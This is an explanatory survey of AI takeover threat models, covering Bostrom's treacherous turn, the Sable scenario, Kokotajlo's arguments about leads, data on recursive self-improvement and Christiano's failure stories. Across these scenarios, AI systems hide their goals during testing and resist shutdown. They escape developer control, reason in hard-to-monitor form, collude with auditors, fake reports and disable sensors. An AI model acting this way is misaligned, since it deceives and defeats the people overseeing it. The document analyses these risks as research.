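# How AI systems could take over: scenarios and structured analyses

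## What is an AI takeover, and how do researchers analyse one?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the future at people's expense. The idea has long appeared in science fiction. Since about 2008, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have also treated it as a practical question, asking what would have to go wrong, and in what order, for it to happen. Experts disagree sharply over whether it could happen.

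*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), a post on a discussion site for AI safety research, gives a definition broad enough for most of this work. A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have "goals that aren't desirable by human standards". AI systems that made those decisions in pursuit of goals people endorse would not count. The systems might use force or deceit, or people might hand them one decision after another. The definition doesn't specify what happens to people afterwards. It also sets no threshold for "most consequential", so a gradual takeover may have no definite date.

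### Outcomes that resemble a takeover

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. In one of the two stories in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, people survive and grow richer for a while, but lose any real ability to influence where their society goes. Extinction could also come without a takeover. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes "decay" scenarios, in which AI makes civilisation fragile enough to collapse, for example through a cascade of failures in linked infrastructure.

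Either outcome might be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Whether a takeover by itself counts as one is partly a moral question. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assume that it does not. In their model, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) can hold complete power over humanity, but a catastrophe occurs only if the system uses that power to cause one. They call this assumption contestable and adopt it as a starting point for analysis.

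Disempowerment, the lasting loss of people's ability to steer their own future, could also happen without any AI system seizing power. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives the example of a world in which AI systems run so many things that people can no longer understand or shape what happens. Bales, a philosopher, reserves "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power. Clarke and Martin's wider definition includes Christiano's slow story, in which people give decisions away, because the goals of AI systems still end up steering society. A world too complicated for anyone's goals to steer would be disempowerment without being a takeover in either sense.

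Finally, a group of people might use obedient AI systems to seize power over everyone else. Their victims could lose as much as they would if AI systems seized power for themselves, but the AI systems would be serving human goals.

### When AI systems gain power, do people lose it?

Bales argues that even if AI systems acquire enormous power, it doesn't follow without further argument that people must lose theirs, because that inference confuses two senses of "power".

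Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate, and in that case one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and one person can gain it without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to. Bales takes his notion of power from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where it means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. That AI systems would seek power in this sense does not by itself imply that humans would lose any.

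AI systems might want power over people to use human labour or to stop people from shutting them down. Bales points out that these two arguments hold only in a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weak systems could not control people, and vastly superior ones would have little to gain from human work and little to fear from human resistance. The arguments are also strongest if force serves an AI system better than trade, but trade between nations is often cheaper than war.

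The other argument does not depend on such a zone. AI systems that gather land, energy and factories may leave too little for people, even if the systems do not aim to control anyone. The outcome is worse if they have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, forever, could use all of the world's resources, while one asked for advice on a single stock trade within the next minute has little use for them.

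Bales separates three kinds of human loss, and they need not arrive together:

| Form of disempowerment | What people lose | When AI power would plausibly cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | AI systems benefit from controlling people, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The capacity to build a good daily life, including food, shelter and relationships | AI systems with broadly-scoped goals take most resources or impose harsh controls |
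| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation | AI systems with broadly-scoped goals direct most resources, even if people keep some |

In Bales's most telling case, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People could go on living well and governing themselves but would have no say in most of what happened. He leaves it partly open whether to call this disempowerment.

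Under Clarke and Martin's definition the galactic case is a takeover, since AI systems make the largest decisions. Disenfranchisement therefore comes with a takeover almost by definition, while incapacitation and the active exercise of domination need further argument. (Some philosophers hold that the mere ability to control people at will already dominates them. On that view a takeover would usually bring domination at once. Bales accepts that this is likely and concentrates on control that AI systems actually exercise.)

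The paper is a limited guide to risk because Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks only what follows. He also sets aside most of the ways in which many systems with modest goals might together cause an outcome that none of them aims at, though several well-known takeover stories depend on this. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we assume radically superhuman systems with unbounded goals, and much weaker otherwise. He considers the existing arguments for that assumption speculative. Leading AI researchers disagree about the risk. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

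### Basic concepts

Explanations of why an AI system would have bad goals usually begin with training, when developers adjust the system until it scores well on an objective. Outer misalignment means that the objective fails to capture what people want. For example, a policing system trained to reduce reported crime may suppress complaints. Inner misalignment means that the system acquires a goal different from the objective. A system that acquires the goal of avoiding shutdown, for instance, might score well because its developers would shut it down otherwise.

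Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. For instance, a trading system that aims to make unlimited money has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, one of which centres on power-seeking.

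An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes a fictional company that uses each new model to speed up the research that produces the next. An intelligence explosion might give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and control the world. An AI system would have this advantage if no coalition of governments and rival systems could stop it.

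Unipolar scenarios have one dominant AI system or project, such as a system in one laboratory that surpasses the rest of the world. Multipolar scenarios have many systems or projects, such as thousands of AI-run firms that together control an economy nobody can shut down.

Other terms describe the human side. Competitive pressure is the incentive to build or deploy risky systems because rivals will, as when a bank automates its lending despite doubts because other banks already have. A warning shot is a limited accident that shows people a larger danger before it arrives. A fraud by one automated company could be one. Clarke and Martin use "hackability" for how far people can correct misalignment with successive small fixes, such as a new audit rule after each fraud. The point of no return is the moment after which people cannot regain control. It may pass before anyone notices, for example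 if generals discover only in a crisis that their automated forces ignore orders.

### Scenarios and structured analyses

A threat model is an account of what causes a harm and how. Researchers mainly present their threat models as scenarios, which are concrete stories of one way events could unfold, or as structured analyses, which break many possible courses of events into causes, premises or variables.

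Christiano remarks that an automated corporation might "just take the money and run". As a small example, suppose a freight company gives control of its prices, contracts and bank accounts to an AI system trained to raise reported profit. In the first year the system cuts fuel costs and wins customers, and the directors stop reading the accounts closely. In the second year it finds that payments between shell companies raise reported profit more cheaply than moving freight does. When an auditor asks questions, the system produces convincing invoices. It then transfers the company's reserves to foreign accounts that only it can use, and the drivers go unpaid.

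Written out like this, the course of events is mostly coherent, and its gaps are easy to find. It is unclear why the bank allowed the transfer, or why a system that aims at reported profit would move the cash out of reach. Perhaps the system wanted to protect its figures from correction, or perhaps it had picked up some other goal in training. The scenario's writer has to choose between these explanations, and the choice matters because a better measure of profit would help in one case and might do nothing in the other.

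The same danger as a structured analysis is three conditions:

1. The system pursues a goal that departs from what the owners want.
2. It controls enough money and contracts to act on that goal.
3. The people overseeing it fail to notice, or cannot reverse the damage in time.

The owners lose their company only if all three hold. The invoices and the month of March have gone, so the list also covers a system that bribes the auditor, or one that runs a hospital. Each condition suggests its own remedy. An analyst can also put numbers on the list:

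P(loss) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 30%, the result is 6%. Each chance after the first has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. A system with a hidden goal may also be good at concealing its actions, so multiplying three separately estimated chances could give a badly wrong answer. To describe a takeover, the second condition would have to cover the main decisions of a whole society.

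The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to be right, since each added detail could be wrong. Christiano concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely to come true, and Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the real future would probably differ from *AI 2027* in many ways. He and his colleagues argue that the exercise was still useful because "painting the whole picture" made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Wei Dai raised another concern in the discussion under Christiano's essay, that one vivid story could stick in people's minds as the main or only danger.

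Structured analyses are better at showing where people disagree. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung argues that because disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, AI systems with such goals will try to do it. Bales examines a similar step, and because Dung states it as a separate premise, a reader can reject it and keep the rest of the argument. Barrett and Baum list other uses for such models, including deciding which early events to monitor and which interventions might help. But a list of conditions doesn't cover causes that its author failed to think of. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that the classical methods, developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries, assume that engineers can broadly specify in advance how a system might fail, and that AI systems fit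 this assumption poorly. They add that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing them.

Some works combine the forms. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* pairs a short narrative with the dangerous capabilities that AI systems would need to carry out the takeover.

### The main works, 2008 to 2026

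Some of the analyses are older than some of the scenarios. Barrett and Baum built their model from the existing literature three years before Christiano's essay and nine years before *AI 2027*. Kaj Sotala's report on the many separate routes to a takeover also predates several of the scenarios that Clarke and Martin compared.

- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky publishes the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.
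- 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- 2016: Barrett and Baum publish their model of pathways to catastrophe.
- 2019: Christiano posts *What failure looks like*.
- 2021: Kokotajlo posts *What 2026 Looks Like* in August, and Clarke and Martin post their comparison in September, by which time Andrew Critch has written *Production Web*. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI appears in draft.
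- 2022: Ajeya Cotra posts *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, and Holden Karnofsky posts *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*.
- 2023: Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside publish *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.
- 2024: Bales publishes his working paper on takeover and disempowerment.
- 2025: Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish *AI 2027*.
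- 2026: Jackson and colleagues publish their list of open problems in AI risk modelling.

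## How could a single AI system take control?

In the oldest detailed accounts of an AI takeover, a single system becomes far more capable than anything else in the world, hides its intentions for as long as it has to, and then acts. The main versions date from 2008 to 2025 and differ a good deal, but all assume that AI systems can greatly speed up AI research and that one system or project can get far ahead of the others.

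### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known early case that such an explosion could end in catastrophe, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*.

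The chapter begins by arguing that people think they understand AI when they don't, and that there is little data to correct them. They tend to imagine that an intelligent machine would have roughly human motives, but those motives come from an evolutionary history that a machine would not share. The gap between a slow learner and Einstein also looks enormous to them, but it is small compared with the gap between a mouse and a human. An AI system might therefore seem unimpressive for years and then quickly cross the whole human range.

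Yudkowsky compares an AI system suddenly crossing a threshold in self-improvement to the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away as long as each fission triggered less than one further fission on average, but it grew exponentially when that average reached 1.0006. An AI system's progress could take off in the same way, without a large design change just beforehand, if each improvement it makes to itself leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size.

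The first system to pass this threshold might then determine the future, because its lead over any rival still below the threshold would keep growing. What it did would depend on its goals. A system with almost any goal could find a use for the matter that people are made of, so it would not need to hate them to kill them. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers must work out how to give an AI system good goals before they build one this capable.

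This is an argument that a sudden jump is possible. It contains no estimate of how many further improvements a real AI system would find. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether AI systems would be able to improve themselves in this way. Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small innovations that spread between firms, so no single project would outgrow the rest of the economy.

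### Bostrom's four phases

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, turned the argument into a sequence of events in chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, gives the four phases roughly as follows:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed" AI. It depends on them at first but becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The system takes over most of the work of improving itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion. It acquires whatever important abilities it still lacked.
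3. Covert preparation. The system makes a robust long-term plan. It pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from its developers' control.
4. Overt implementation. The system is now so strong that it has no reason to hide, and it pursues its goals openly.

Bostrom calls the important abilities, such as strategy, hacking and persuasion, "superpowers". To have one, a system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area.

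The second phase carries most of the weight. Bostrom describes its speed with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies most of this effort itself, the effort grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's capability then grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, capability grows even faster. Recalcitrance could also rise because the easy improvements come first. If it rises quickly enough, progress slows however capable the system is. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he had no measurements of optimisation power or recalcitrance.

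He claims that we can predict the general result of the last phase without knowing how a superintelligence would carry it out, "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that humans have arranged in advance. These are substantial conditions. The prediction would not cover a system with several near-equals, for instance.

### The treacherous turn

The third phase creates a problem for testing. Developers would naturally keep a new system confined, watch how it behaves, and give it more freedom if it behaves well. Bostrom points out that a system with bad goals also has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because otherwise its developers would change it or shut it down. That reason disappears once the system is strong enough to win, and he calls the resulting switch to bad behavior a treacherous turn.

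The point can be put in terms of evidence:

odds of safety after a test = odds before × P(good behaviour if safe) ÷ P(good behaviour if unsafe)

Suppose a safe system passes every test and an unsafe one fails one test in ten. A single pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by about 1.1, and fifty independent passes multiply them by almost 200. But if the unsafe system recognises tests and always passes them, the odds stay the same however many tests the developers run.

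So the danger depends on whether a system becomes good at deceiving people before someone catches it doing so badly. It is much more likely to succeed in an intelligence explosion lasting days than in one lasting years, since a slow rise would probably include a long period of clumsy attempts. If developers could read a system's reasoning, they might also find its plan even when its behaviour was perfect. Bostrom's argument is strongest against inferring future good behaviour from past good behaviour, and it applies less to other kinds of evidence.

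### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), updated the story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the opening, according to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more computers it runs on at once. It also reasons in strings of numbers rather than English, which makes its thoughts hard to monitor.

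Galvanic sets Sable to work on a large set of math problems with an enormous amount of computing power. While working on them, Sable realizes that it wants things its developers never intended, and that they would correct it if they knew. It behaves well, and Galvanic sells Sable's services to other companies. A copy then escapes to computers outside Galvanic's control. It acquires money and human helpers, most of whom don't know who they are working for, and it holds back rival AI projects. Later it causes a pandemic that comes in several waves. The survivors need AI systems to do the work of the dead, which gives Sable still more control, and people eventually die out.

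The Sable scenario keeps much of Bostrom's sequence, including the hidden intentions, the escape and the single winner. But Sable starts as a commercial neural network whose goals emerged in training, so the story is mainly about inner misalignment. The intelligence explosion also comes much later. Sable puts off making itself vastly smarter because it can't be sure that the smarter version would keep its goals, and by the time it solves this problem it has already beaten humanity. Bostrom's system is superintelligent before it begins to prepare, whereas Sable has to win with less intelligence, over a longer time, and with more chances for people to notice.

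The book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, briefly explains these choices. The authors chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, but still not careful enough, partly because they consider that realistic. They meant the expansion to be especially slow and easy to follow compared with other scenarios they find plausible.

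AI in Context made Sable more like existing systems in its video version of the scenario. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that it did so because the book gives Sable abilities, such as reasoning in raw numbers, that the most powerful models of the time lacked but could plausibly acquire within a few years.

Reviewers mostly aimed at the argument around the story. Lawfare's review considers the central thesis unproven, because it depends on three open questions that the authors don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, objects that a book with this title ought to contain evidence, and that it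 offers parables, analogies and a long piece of fiction instead. (Mechanize is an AI company, so its founders have a stake in the question, though this doesn't make the objection wrong.)

Yudkowsky and Soares's general answer is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without predicting where each molecule will go. They present Sable as one possible path. This is a fair defence of the story's details, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint, because it doesn't establish that the outcome is as predictable as the melting of ice.

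Another objection, made by Clara Collier in *Asterisk*, is that the book needs something like Yudkowsky's older claim of an abrupt intelligence explosion but no longer argues for it. If progress is gradual, people can study weaker systems and use them to help control stronger ones. The book's answer is that there will still be a first system capable of defeating humanity, and methods that worked on weaker systems will have to work on that one at the first attempt. A sympathetic reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agrees with her that details matter but contrasts her review with others that kept sight of the larger argument.

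I don't think either side has settled this. Even if progress is gradual, there is still a first real test, but how much it differs from earlier tests depends on how large the steps are.

Some critics accept much of the danger but not the book's near-certainty. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, for example, puts the risk far lower. Harms, who works with the book's authors at MIRI, disagrees with his reasoning but credits him with getting the most important part right. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* among the critiques. The question in Carlsmith's title matters for Sable because strange motives lead to a takeover only if they also favour seizing power when the chance comes.

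### Kokotajlo's gradual route to a single winner

Many people who doubt the sudden jump expect something like a faster Industrial Revolution, with progress spread over many competing projects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff makes such a multipolar world more likely, because competitors have time to catch up, and that this world is less exposed to a treacherous turn by any one system.

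In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if the future resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He put the chance of this happening in such a future at 30% or more. He reasoned that during the industrial era, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between 3 years and 0.3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and a project might maintain one by keeping its discoveries secret while using what others publish.

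Whether this works depends on what speeds up. If AI research runs 100 times faster while people change jobs, leak documents and spy at their usual pace, rivals need about as long as before to learn a secret. A one-year lead is then no harder to keep than it is now, but it equals a century of progress at today's pace. If the whole economy speeds up by the same factor, including the leaks and the spying, a one-year lead still equals a century of progress, but keeping it is as hard as keeping a 100-year lead today, which no company has ever done. The real case would probably fall in between, because human institutions change more slowly than software.

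Paul Christiano objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology gives up the income it needs for computers and other people's inventions. In a fast-growing economy, he argued, its investors would soon be poor compared with its rivals. He agreed, however, that a major state could pull ahead and win a war. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

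A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has ten secret ideas and its rivals discover ten ideas a year, it is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to a hundred a year, the same ten ideas put it only about five weeks ahead. The lead in time of a project that gets most of its ideas from public sources will therefore shrink as the whole field accelerates, even while it accumulates more secret ideas.

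He withdrew the original argument but kept part of its conclusion. He thought a single corporation would probably be doing enough to win if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the speed-up. He also pointed out that a company does not have to fight a government if it can gain control of one from within. It remains unclear whether victory depends on how many months ahead one side is or on how many ideas only that side has. If it depends on ideas, his correction weakens the argument less than it first appears to.

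### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Yudkowsky's threshold now has a rough empirical counterpart. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In the simplified form that they compare with data, it requires:

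return to research × research gain per unit of AI capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because AI algorithms' efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last term at 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. At that level, each extra point leads to just enough additional research to produce the next one.

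They estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Loosely speaking, the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's reactor would be about 0.6.

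Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe the figure is rising. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the recent value would already be above 15%.

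Other measures have risen too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

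Several things could still stop the loop. Researchers need computers for experiments, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, found that experiments took most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. Additional AI researchers would have to share the same computers. AI systems may also speed up only some parts of the work. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency, and after that the slower parts of the work would limit progress, so the growth spurt would end.

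Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that affect the wider economy, and they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. If so, a system could become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at strategy or persuasion, and Bostrom's second phase would not lead directly to his third. This would affect Sable less, since it wins before its intelligence explosion, but it would still need to acquire the broad abilities some other way.

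### How large are the leads?

The public record shows a close race between AI models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

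Seven weeks is short even by Kokotajlo's standards. He thought 30 years of industrial-era progress would be sufficient. Seven weeks would equal about 13 years of that progress at 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, and little more than one year at 10 times the speed.

However, the count tracks models rather than companies, so a company that overtakes its own model ends one lead and begins another. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and it scored about three points higher. Many of the differences in score are also too small to be sure of. In Epoch AI's data to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely.

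Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. This is evidence against a single project being decisively ahead now. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Cunningham and colleagues expect that under a self-sustaining acceleration even small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps in capability and power.

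### What the public data leave out

These rankings date each model from when the company released or announced it. They can't show how long the company had been using the model internally, or whether it has a better one that it doesn't intend to sell. Epoch AI's table includes an unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but has no score for it.

The single-system accounts need evidence about unreleased models, which public scores don't provide. In Kokotajlo's version, the leading companies "go quiet" and keep their best discoveries for their own research. Such a company might keep releasing ordinary products, and the public lead might keep changing every few weeks while its private lead grew. Close scores suggest that rivals were at a similar level when they trained the models they released, but not that their unreleased models are equally close.

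The evidence on self-improvement has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research, and estimates of the computing power behind models since 2024 are uncertain. They ask companies to publish that spending, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, and the share of technical advances that AI systems produce.

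## How could people lose control to many AI systems?

If the leading AI projects stay within a few months of one another, perhaps no single system will get far enough ahead to take over alone. Several researchers think people could still lose control. In their accounts, huge numbers of AI systems run companies, police forces and armies, each doing a limited job for someone, until people can no longer change what the systems do together. The researchers disagree about the main cause, and so about whether making every AI system do what its owner wants would be enough to prevent this.

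### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano writes that unless AI progress is very fast, failure probably won't look like a powerful, malicious system surprising its creators and quickly gaining a decisive advantage. The first of the essay's two parts describes a failure that doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to improve much faster at tasks where attempts can be scored than at tasks where they can't. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count which ones work, and send more of those. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is harder because nobody can score the attempts, so the helper has to understand what would make one choice better than the other.

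People would try to use this power by choosing measurable stand-ins, or proxies, for what they care about. He gives four examples of how the proxies could come apart from the real goals:

| What people want | What the AI systems optimise | What eventually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that serve consumers | Profit | Companies manipulate consumers, capture regulators, extort and steal |
| Investments that let owners affect the world | Owners' belief that they are having an effect | Advisers manipulate owners into thinking they have had an impact |
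| Safe streets | Few complaints and a reported sense of security | Police hide their failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens |
| Laws that solve problems | The appearance of solving them | Lawmakers' systems weaken people's ability to see the problems |

For a while people notice these failures and choose better proxies. But as society becomes more complicated, improving the proxies also becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to trial and error too, with another measurable goal. A country that stops doing this will fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since the trouble looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a date on which everyone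 agrees that people have lost control.

The argument depends on AI being much more useful for manipulating people than for helping them understand the world. Christiano gives good reasons to expect a gap, but doesn't estimate how large it would become. If AI systems turn out to be good at explaining things truthfully, people might be able to keep correcting the proxies for much longer.

### Systems that seek influence

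In the second part, some AI systems do want influence. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that raise its score. Christiano argues that once models understand the world well enough, a model that wants influence will score well, because good work earns it more responsibility. Developers could not use the scores to tell it apart from a model that simply wants to do the job.

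He didn't know how often training would produce such models. They could be common, because a wide range of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is quite specific. But training changes a model in small steps, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. That would help less if the goal stayed slightly wrong, because a bit more influence-seeking could then raise the model's score as much as correcting the goal would. Overall, he considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

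Influence-seeking behavior would also be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares attempts to suppress such systems to an immune system, which works only while it has some advantage in knowledge over what it fights. The immune system would itself have to consist of AI systems if it were fighting AI systems that outthink people, and the same kind of training would produce both.

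At first, influence-seeking AI systems mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, and people repair the damage. For example, an automated police system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. Once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at the same time, an influence-seeking system may gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well.

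Christiano expected the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. This puts other systems in conditions unlike their training, so they fail too, and frightened people add failures of their own. Afterwards, the survivors share the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of.

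A good safety record is weak evidence against correlated failures, in which many systems fail at once. Suppose 1,000 automated systems each have a 1% chance of failing in any given week. If they fail independently, about ten break down each week and engineers fix them. If instead all 1,000 fail together whenever a certain kind of shock arrives, and that shock has a 1% chance of arriving each week, the average is still ten failures a week, but there is a 59% chance that a whole year passes without any.

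One reader later described this part as Bostrom's treacherous turn happening piecemeal in many systems across society. In this version, no system has to be able to defeat humanity alone. The systems might not even need to communicate, since each could detect on its own that people can no longer recover.

In the discussion under the essay, Wei Dai and Christiano considered other ways AI could end in disaster. For example, countries might destroy each other with AI weapons, or people might use obedient systems to create a future with very little value. These scenarios show the limits of the essay's scope more than they weaken its argument, because Christiano set out to describe only what happens if AI systems are not trying to do what people want.

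Carl Shulman and Christiano discussed whether the stereotypical robot armies were really absent from the scenario. They could easily appear in the second part, since AI systems would be running the military. The first part is less clear, because if society judges safety partly by whether security cameras show killings, AI systems might keep people safe or might fake the footage.

### The factory that colluded with its auditors

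Readers also complained that the essay had few concrete details. Christiano supplied some in 2021 in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent than he expected, and inner misalignment is a surprisingly small problem. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, so it isn't his central forecast. It shows how things could go wrong even if people respond sensibly to every problem they find.

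AI systems run factories, finance and shipping, design weapons, and build more factories. Before long, nobody can tell by looking at a factory design whether it is good, so people judge by results. The narrator's factory then colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports a great fourth quarter based on revenue that doesn't exist.

As a simple fix, if someone later corrects an audit, the owners train the system on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. The system learns to aim for good figures in next year's books as well as this quarter's. People also audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices and record their email. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it.

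For a long time, these measures reduce fraud at the factory. But the system is still aiming for a good record, and the owners have only made that record harder to fake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose real production takes the system 100 units of effort and deceiving one check takes 10. With five checks, fraud takes 50 units, less than real production. The owners increase the number of checks to 20, which raises the effort of fraud to 200, and the system goes back to real production. But if AI progress halves the effort needed to deceive a check each year, fraud takes 100 units after one year and 50 after two. Doubling the checks to 40 would delay the return to fraud by one year.

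The fixes also hide the problem, because they eliminate the small, clumsy frauds that people would have caught and learned from. Only frauds good enough to beat all the checks together remain, and nobody expects them because the reports have been excellent for years. Meanwhile, AI systems have taken over building the sensors and communications networks. People train watchdog systems to look for danger, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, and eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones.

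In the end the machines break the whole detection system, and no report shows it. They disable sensors, seize data centres, and permanently replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill people who try to intervene. Experts aren't very surprised, because they had known for some time that they couldn't build better sensors. People could have shut everything down earlier, but a country that did so alone would have made itself militarily irrelevant.

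One reader asked Christiano why an inspector system wouldn't expose the plot for a large reward. He answered that if people could understand the evidence, they would already have trained systems to explain it to them. The story depends on plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out all the pitfalls. Christiano said this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his own view. He thought it more likely that AI systems would have time to help solve the alignment problem before the world became so hard to understand.

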